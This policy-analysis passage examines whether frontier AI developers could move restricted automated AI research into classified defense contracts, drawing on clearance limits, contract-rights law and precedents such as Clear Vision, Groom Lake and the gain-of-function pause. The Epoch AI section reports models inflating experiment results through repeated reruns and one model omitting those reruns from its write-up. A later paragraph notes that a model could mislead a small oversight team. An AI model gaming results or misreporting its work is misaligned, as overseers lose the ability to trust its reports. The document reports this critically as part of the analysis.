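Published credits give a rough idea of how many people work on a frontier model. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 contributors, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on V3 names about 200. A classified project could more plausibly recruit a team of DeepSeek's size.

Security clearance requirements would limit who could do the work. MacroPolo, a former think tank, found that 37% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in the US and 38% in China. Some of those who studied abroad are US citizens, but many could not get an ordinary clearance. Even for a citizen, a top secret clearance can take more than six months.

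Some researchers who qualified would refuse to take part. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had been through "a very public fight with its own staff over controversial defense contracts". More than 3,000 Google employees signed an earlier letter against Project Maven, according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a study of how the Pentagon acquires rights in AI systems. Google refused to cancel the project but later decided not to seek more Maven contracts.

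### How far AI research is automated

If AI systems could do most of the research, a project would need fewer people with clearances. The developers' own measurements show that agents already do much of the work but still depend on people.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google listed its warning thresholds for automating and accelerating this research as not reached, and puts the chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027 at about 30%.

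Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, sounded more impressed in November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two statements are compatible if AI helps with many steps but people still connect those steps.

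OpenAI describes a similar mixture. It announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents could finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Longer tasks needed more supervision. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

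#### Epoch AI's test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether models can invent a training method. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the paper on that method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to develop a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access.

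Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% after Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains from repeated runs.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. The researchers had to check everything by hand.

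Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, seemed to remember the human paper from their training data but still did not fully solve the task. This suggests that the difficulty is in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

#### Other evidence and the trend

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes another test, in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both pieces of research. The newest models also have shortcomings. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

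These results may not hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. IFP cites a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If OpenAI meets its goal, the need for large teams could shrink much sooner.

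### Whether automation would make the research easier to hide

Automation could make frontier research easier to move into contract work by reducing the number of people it requires. If agents took over enough of the work that a program with 200 researchers could run with 20, the developer would need 180 fewer clearances, and far fewer people could resign in protest, talk to a reporter or file a complaint. Agents can also work around the clock in a sealed facility. Epoch AI's test resembled such a facility in that it cut the models off from the internet.

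Some of this research would need little equipment. One Epoch AI trial takes 3,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 GPUs can supply in three hours. An agency could run hundreds of such trials on a classified system much smaller than a frontier data center and keep any methods that worked.

Training a full-size successor still requires chips and electricity, even when automation removes people from the process. Automation may even increase the demand for chips, since agents can propose experiments faster than people can. Fortune (2026) reported in September that experiments per OpenAI researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. eWeek points out that the available computing power had also grown substantially, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

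A developer that moved this much computing to a secret project would have less for its customers. Google's parent expected to be short of computing capacity throughout 2026, according to *Google DeepMind After the Merger*. Customers, cloud suppliers and the developer's engineers could notice if a large block of chips became unavailable, even if only 20 people knew why.

A very small team would also have trouble checking the work. When the models in Epoch AI's test inflated their results, researchers could read the transcripts and rerun the analysis. On a classified project, only cleared staff could do this. If 20 people were watching thousands of experiments, a model could easily mislead them about whether a method worked or a safety test had succeeded.

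Automation doesn't yet make a secret frontier program practical, because people still have to guide much of the work. As the work needs less human guidance, the shortage of cleared staff will matter less and the shortage of classified computing will matter more. The same progress would also help a developer keep in-house research secret without a government contract.

### Who would own the results

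A developer would be much more interested in contract research if it could sell the results. Contractors usually keep ownership of the data and software they develop, but the government gets a license whose breadth depends mainly on who paid for the development.

Under the Pentagon's ordinary rules for custom software, the government gets unlimited rights if it paid for all the development, so it can give the software to anyone, including a rival developer, for any purpose. If the government and the contractor both paid, the government can normally share the software with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use. That restriction usually ends after five years. If the contractor paid for everything, the government's rights are much narrower. For software already sold to the public, the government generally accepts the contractor's commercial license.

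Officials can apply these rules to separate parts of a project. A developer could pay for its general training code itself and let the Pentagon pay for a module that adapts the model to military data. The developer would need good records to prove who paid for each part.

Different rules apply to inventions. A company can usually keep the patent rights to an invention it makes under a Pentagon research contract, while the government gets a free license to use it. But the company must report the invention to the agency and can lose its rights if it doesn't. The rule covers inventions that the company first makes work during the contract, even if its staff had the idea earlier. In 2004 a federal appeals court let the Army take title to part of a gas mask design because the contractor, Campbell Plastics, had not reported the invention properly. A developer that preferred to keep a training method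 as a trade secret might have to describe it to the government.

Energy Department contracts can be less favorable to large companies, because the government normally takes title to their inventions unless the department waives its claim. Intelligence agencies can also keep title if they need it to protect their operations.

Other transaction agreements leave most of this to negotiation. The developer could try to keep everything, but the Pentagon has reasons to ask for more. Trope describes August 2025 guidance on the rights officials should seek in AI systems. The Pentagon wants to be able to modify and upgrade a system throughout its life, in some cases without the original contractor, because it has often depended on a single supplier for changes to weapons. Upgrading a language model can mean training it further, so full upgrade rights might require the training code, data and methods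 that a developer guards most closely.

A developer could also find it hard to leave a defense contract. Trope notes that ordinary ones require the company to keep working while the two sides settle a dispute. If a developer became worried about the successor it was training, it might have to continue until an official agreed to stop, or risk breaching the contract. An other transaction agreement could give the developer a clearer right to withdraw.

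### Getting the results into commercial products

Classification could stop a developer from using research results even if it owned them. If its researchers discovered a better training method under a classified contract and the Pentagon classified the method, the company could not use it in its commercial models until the government declassified it. The researchers also could not explain it to colleagues who lacked clearances. If the commercial team later had the same idea independently, the company might have trouble proving that nobody had passed it along.

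The model itself could present a similar problem, because users can sometimes get a model to reveal material from its training data. German explains that many secure government systems therefore let a model look up classified documents without training on them. The Pentagon would be unlikely to let a company sell a successor model trained on secret reports. A successor trained only on unclassified data would be easier to release, but the government might still classify its abilities or the methods behind it.

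The outcome would depend largely on the written guide that lists what the contractor must keep secret. An agency could classify only the military tests and the intended missions, leaving the general training methods free for commercial use. A developer would want that arrangement before it committed its best ideas. But officials who had paid for a military advantage might not want competitors, or China, to learn the methods from a commercial release.

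How the developer and the agency split the cost would also matter. The more the developer pays, the stronger its rights to the results, but the weaker its case for immunity from state law and for classifying the work. More government money and direction would strengthen that case but give the agency more control over what the developer may sell.

Civilian rules could also apply again once a model is released commercially. A federal ban might forbid the release even if Congress had exempted the military research that produced the model.

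Under a short limit, such as a 90-day wait, a developer has little commercial reason to move its research into a classified program, because the results could stay classified long after the wait ended. Under a long ban, it might accept that restriction to keep its team together and earn government revenue. In either case, an unclassified contract with generous commercial rights would be more attractive, and the developer could start without waiting for a secure data center.

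## How earlier limits on research treated military contractors

Nobody has shown that a developer moved restricted AI research into a defense contract, so evidence of how a limit holds up against secret military work has to come from other fields. The US has restricted work on biological weapons, experiments on people, the handling of hazardous waste, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Secret government work strained the rules on weapons, human subjects, and waste. By contrast, the restriction on virus experiments applied only to government-funded research.

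### Biodefense and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile germs in types or amounts that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, point out that the treaty does not define defensive research and provides no way to catch a country that cheats. In 1990 Congress made it a crime for private persons to break the ban, with the same exception for protective purposes, so whether a contractor's work is legal also depends on its purpose.

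In 1997 the CIA began a project called Clear Vision to study a small Soviet bomb that releases germs as a fine mist. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs. Its spies failed to obtain one, so it built a replica without a fuse and some other parts. It ran two sets of tests on the replica at Battelle, a nonprofit research organization in Ohio that does a lot of government work.

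Miller and colleagues also describe a germ factory that the Pentagon built in Nevada around then, using only parts that anyone could buy. Pentagon experts wanted to show how easily a terrorist group or hostile government could do the same. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, calls the project Bacchus and says the Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored it. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real germs.

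The Defense Intelligence Agency took part in Project Jefferson, a broader effort to anticipate new biological and chemical threats. In 1997, Russian scientists published an account of a modified anthrax strain that defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters. Russia promised the US a sample but never sent one. In early 2001, the agency drew up plans for Battelle to create the strain so the agency could test the vaccine that American soldiers were receiving.

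#### Whether the treaty allowed the work

The CIA's own lawyers approved Clear Vision because its purpose was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it had begun. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which also found no violation.

The dispute reopened after the tests ended in 2000, and this time officials did not agree. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing or acquiring weapons covered even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The treaty's text gives that argument some support, because its clause on delivery equipment does not repeat the exception for protective purposes. The CIA could answer that a bomb without a fuse was not designed for use in war. It ended the project in the last year of the Clinton administration but still insisted that the tests were legal.

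Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke defended the anthrax plan in the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), saying that the treaty lets a country keep small quantities of a known agent to study how to protect people from it. Alexander Gorbovsky, a senior official in Russia's Munitions Agency, replied that developing vaccines was legal but developing a new strain of anthrax would violate the ban, according to the Acronym Institute. Gorbovsky was not a neutral judge, since Russian scientists had made the strain first. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal."

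#### Whether the US should have declared it

Members of the treaty have made a political but not legally binding commitment to exchange annual reports, which since 1991 have been supposed to describe national biodefense programs. According to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*, which is weakly sourced on this subject, the US did not disclose the project in its reports. If so, the US broke that commitment but did not necessarily violate the treaty.

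A draft protocol under negotiation would have imposed a stronger duty, requiring countries to declare where they did certain kinds of defensive research and to accept international inspections. Inspectors would probably have had access to Battelle's laboratory in West Jefferson, Ohio. President Bush rejected the draft in 2001, and administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason.

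Clarke denied that the secrecy of these projects had anything to do with the decision. But she listed the information the protocol would reveal about American biodefense among its faults, so her explanation partly overlaps with the one she denied.

#### How the projects came out

Reporters revealed all three projects on September 4, 2001. The Acronym Institute notes that officials had known about the article since May, but the newspaper published it only after the US had rejected the protocol. Other countries therefore debated inspections without knowing what the inspectors might have found.

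Former members of the Clinton administration told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the germ factory to the White House, and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programs. Clarke described a long series of legal reviews, consultations between agencies and briefings to Congress, but she was speaking mainly of the anthrax plan. Review was evidently thorough for some projects and poor for others. Clarke said she did not think the disclosures had harmed the program.

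On the day of the exposure, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld confirmed that the administration still planned to go ahead with the anthrax tests, as Watson (2001) reported in *Secret US germ tests threat to treaty*. The September 11 attacks came a week later. Allied governments said privately that they would have protested openly if sympathy for the US had not outweighed their anger.

Battelle did not suffer either. In December 2006 it won the contract to run a new federal biodefense center at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The government had originally intended all of the center's work to be classified, according to *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019).

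A limit on automated AI research with an exception for defensive work would invite the same reasoning. An agency could pay a developer to have a model train its successor, to learn how quickly a rival's models might improve. It could call the project a threat assessment, even though this is exactly the research the limit was meant to restrict. Unless Congress said otherwise, the agency's own lawyers would probably be the first to decide whether the exception applied.

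### Secret research on human subjects

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. Most of the injections took place at university hospitals doing research under government contract. In 1953 the defense secretary ordered the armed forces to get written consent from the subjects of research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. But he made the order top secret, which limited how many researchers learned of it.

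The *Albuquerque Tribune* revealed the identities of several plutonium patients in 1993. President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments two months later.

#### The committee's findings and the 1997 memorandum

By the time the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in October 1995, government-sponsored research on people had to follow the Common Rule, a policy that 16 federal agencies and departments had adopted. The rule requires subjects to give informed consent and an institutional review board to approve the study. According to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the committee found that agencies could still sponsor classified research on people if it complied with the rule. But the committee's *ACHRE Report* warns that the consent requirement was "not absolute" for classified research.

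The committee accepted that some secret research served national security but wanted it to be rare. It recommended consent in every case and approval by an independent panel of outside experts and citizens with security clearances.

Clinton adopted a weaker version in a March 1997 White House memorandum, *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*. It required each review board to include one cleared member from outside the government, rather than requiring an independent panel. Any member who disagreed with an approval could appeal to the agency head, and then to the White House science director, who could reject the project. The agency head had to approve each project personally. Researchers had to tell subjects that the work was classified and usually had to name the agency behind it.

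The memorandum also required the government to publish how many classified research projects on human subjects were under way each year and how many subjects they involved, so the public would know that the projects existed but not what they were.

#### How far agencies carried it out

In *Statement on Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*, Clinton (1997) recalled promising that the committee's report would not sit on a shelf and gather dust. The memorandum gave agencies one year to write its protections into the Common Rule, but they did not do so. In January 2017, the agencies published the first significant changes to the rule since 1991, according to *Revised Common Rule Changes to the Consent Process and Consent Form*.

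Meanwhile, members of Congress tried to write similar protections into law. Relias Media's *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000* describes a bill that would have denied federal money to classified research if a review board had waived consent. Its sponsors evidently thought the president's order was not enough.

Some agencies adopted the protections through internal rules. The Pentagon's rules require at least one voting board member who does not work for the federal government, and they let dissenting members appeal to the defense secretary, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research*.

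The Energy Department took much longer. Its lawyers concluded in June 2015 that the memorandum was still in effect and applied to contractors as well as staff, according to the department's *Notice of Intent to Develop Notice 443.1*. The department issued rules the following January, almost 19 years after Clinton signed the memorandum. Aftergood (2016), in *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy*, also quotes a department document saying that almost all of its classified research on people was for other federal agencies, which paid the full cost. A gap in one agency's rules could therefore affect research that another agency had ordered.

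The 2017 revision of the Common Rule also added a provision that authorized operational activities in support of intelligence, defense and other national security missions are not research. If an agency can reasonably describe an activity as an operation, the rule's consent and review requirements do not apply. A law that restricted "AI research" without carefully defining it could have the same weakness, because an agency might describe training a new model as maintaining or adapting a military system.

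The memorandum's history is a reason not to rely on a presidential order to restrain secret AI work. The memorandum created no rights enforceable in court, and agencies faced no obvious penalty for missing the deadline. Its provisions are more useful as a model. A similar rule for AI could require the Pentagon to publish the number of classified projects that automate AI research, and let an outsider with a security clearance appeal to an authority above the sponsoring agency.

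### The Groom Lake hazardous waste case

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the main US law on hazardous waste, covers military bases as well as private companies. Federal agencies must list the sites where they store or dispose of such waste, the Environmental Protection Agency must inspect those sites, and the public is entitled to see the reports. The president can exempt a federal site from a requirement if that is in the country's "paramount interest." Each exemption lasts a year unless the president renews it, and the president must report exemptions to Congress every January.

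Former workers at Groom Lake, the secret Air Force site in Nevada better known as Area 51, said that hazardous waste had burned in open trenches there in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that the fumes had caused breathing problems, cancers and rashes. One of them, a sheet metal worker named Wally Kasza, had died by the time the litigation over these claims ended, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won’t review “state secrets” privilege in ‘Area 51’ case* (1998). Two widows and five former workers sued, The Spokesman-Review reported. One suit accused the Air Force of breaking the hazardous waste law, and another accused the EPA of failing to enforce it.

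#### The state secrets claim

The Air Force refused to hand over almost all of the information the workers requested. On February 21, 1995, Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military secrets out of a lawsuit (*Frost v. Perry*, U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, 1996). She listed ten categories of secret information, including program names, budgets and "security sensitive environmental data."

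In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit accepted the state secrets claim. It relied on the "mosaic theory," the idea that harmless-looking facts can reveal a secret when combined. A list of chemicals in the waste, for example, might help a foreign government work out how an aircraft was built. The judges privately read classified Air Force statements that the workers' lawyers could not see. The court concluded that the subject of the suit was itself a state secret and dismissed the case, so no court decided whether the Air Force had broken the law.

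#### The inspection and the president's exemption

The suit against the EPA achieved more. After the workers filed it, EPA staff inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, and the Air Force completed an inventory of its waste. The EPA showed the inspection report to Nevada officials with security clearances, and it signed an agreement with the Air Force on future compliance. The district court found that the suit had gotten the workers much of what they wanted and awarded them part of their legal fees.

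The public still could not see the reports. The district court ruled that the waste law contained no exception for classified information, so the EPA had to publish them unless the president exempted the site. In September 1995 President Clinton exempted it, but only from provisions that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorized people. The Air Force still had to follow the rules on storing and disposing of waste. By comparison, President Carter had exempted Fort Allen, a military base, from the whole law in 1980.

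One of the three appeals judges, Wallace Tashima, disagreed with part of the reasoning. He argued that Congress had made the president personally responsible for each exemption and required a yearly report so that someone would have to answer for the decision. If a department head could withhold the same information by invoking the privilege, nobody would have to renew the decision or tell Congress about it.

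The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998. The Justice Department investigated possible environmental crimes at the site, then closed its file. Eight years later, a researcher discovered that the Air Force had posted some of this supposedly secret kind of information online. It appeared in a safety manual that listed the hazardous byproducts of burning aircraft wreckage, as Aftergood (2006) reported in *Groom Lake-Related Environmental Data Found Online*.

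#### What the case implies for AI contractors

A developer could not invoke the state secrets privilege, which belongs to the government, but the government can step into a lawsuit between other parties to invoke it. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on a 1992 decision in which another court had dismissed a suit against the defense contractor General Dynamics on state secrets grounds. If California sued a developer for breaking its own safety framework during a classified project, the Pentagon could ask the court to exclude the evidence. The state might then lose even if the law applied and the developer had broken it.

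The case also shows that a civilian agency can inspect secret military work without making it public. The EPA had a legal duty to inspect all along, but did so only after private citizens sued. A law that gave cleared inspectors access to classified AI projects would need to set fixed dates for inspections, since the staff and the public might not know enough to demand inspections themselves.

### The pause on gain-of-function funding

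Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other germ new or stronger abilities, often to learn how a dangerous form might evolve. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Officials asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

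The U.S. Government (2014) explained in November that it had stopped ongoing work under contracts, while ongoing work under grants was subject only to the voluntary pause. An agency usually has more power to halt a specific job it has hired a company or university to do than a scientist's own project that it supports with a grant. A laboratory working under a government contract was therefore less free to continue than one funded by a grant or private money.

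The pause allowed an experiment to continue if the head of the agency funding it decided in writing that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. If the Pentagon had funded the experiment, the defense secretary could have made that decision. Military research could therefore continue during the pause, but only if a senior official took responsibility for each exception.

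The National Institutes of Health first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and asked the scientists to check whether it applied to them. Officials published the terms from the beginning. They hoped to finish within a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017, when a new system for reviewing such research replaced it.

#### Research without government money

A company that paid for its own experiments could legally continue them throughout the pause. The National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) reports that participants at a meeting that year noted that existing law did not really cover industry-sponsored research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the same general gap in federal policy on laboratory safety.

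The Trump administration has tried to narrow the gap. In May 2025 the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, and for proposed legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, but it says that stopping all such research in the US would require a further act of Congress.

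However, the new policy gives the government some influence over private work by attaching conditions to federal money. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report risky experiments once a year, even if someone else pays for them. Agencies are to write the policy's penalties into every life sciences contract, grant and other transaction agreement. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

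The gain-of-function policy also gives national security special treatment. An independent body must review research that might turn out to be dangerous, and it normally has 90 days. If the research is critical to national security, the head of an agency can ask for a decision within 30 days, but this does not by itself lift the ban. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), and some scientists warned that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

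A limit of this kind would do little to slow automated AI research, because frontier developers pay for nearly all of their own work. It would stop the Pentagon from sponsoring the research but let companies continue without a contract. A military exemption would create the reverse problem. The reporting rule is a more promising model. Congress could require any developer with a defense agreement to report all of its automated research, whoever pays for it. However, a developer that objected could give up the agreement, and one that the Pentagon had already excluded, as it has Anthropic, would have no agreement to lose.

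### What carries over to AI research

In the biodefense projects and at Groom Lake, government agencies chose secrecy and defended it. Battelle did the work its customers ordered, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it sought the contracts to avoid a rule. The history therefore gives more support to the fear that an agency would sponsor restricted AI research than to the fear that a developer would use a contract to escape a limit.

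The sponsoring agency also tended to rule first on its own case. CIA lawyers approved the CIA's bomb model, and the Air Force secretary decided which facts about an Air Force base were secret. Under the 2014 pause, the head of the agency paying for an experiment could exempt it. A limit on AI research would be harder to avoid if someone outside the Pentagon had to approve each exception, or if the president had to sign each one and report it to Congress every year.

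Clear Vision stayed secret for about four years, and the public did not learn the names of the plutonium patients for almost half a century. A secret AI project could defeat a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days by staying hidden for much less time. These are only the cases that came to light, so they may make exposure look more likely than it is.

### Where the comparison fails

#### The scale of computing

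Biological research can be dangerous on a small scale. The Pentagon built its germ factory from commercial parts, and Battelle needed only a secure laboratory to create one strain of anthrax. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. An agency could not hide a project that size in an ordinary laboratory, and chip suppliers, power companies and cloud providers would know that something large was under way.

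Outside observers might know that a facility exists but not what it is for. Foreign governments and aviation enthusiasts knew about the base at Groom Lake long before officials would discuss it, but secrecy protected what happened inside. A large data center could be just as visible, and observers still might not know whether it was being used to answer analysts' questions or to train a successor model.

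The comparison with biology is closer for the early stages of AI research, because a modest classified system could run small experiments like those in Epoch AI's test. Using the resulting methods in a frontier model would still take far more computing power.

#### Who leads the field

The government had more control over research in the earlier cases. It ran the Groom Lake site and decided what Battelle would build. Many of the scientists who altered viruses depended on federal grants, so a pause in funding could stop much of their work.

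In AI, private companies train the most capable models with their own money and sell them to the public. If a civilian limit stopped those companies, the Pentagon could not easily continue the research at the same level. The companies also have more to lose than Battelle did, because ordinary customers could leave and scarce researchers could quit over a secret military project.

However, AI developers would have more to gain from a defense contract than contractors like Battelle did. A vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax has no commercial market, so Battelle could earn little from it beyond its fee. A better way to train AI models could be worth billions of dollars to a developer once it was free to use the method in its own products. Developers may therefore want such contracts more than the history of contractors like Battelle suggests.
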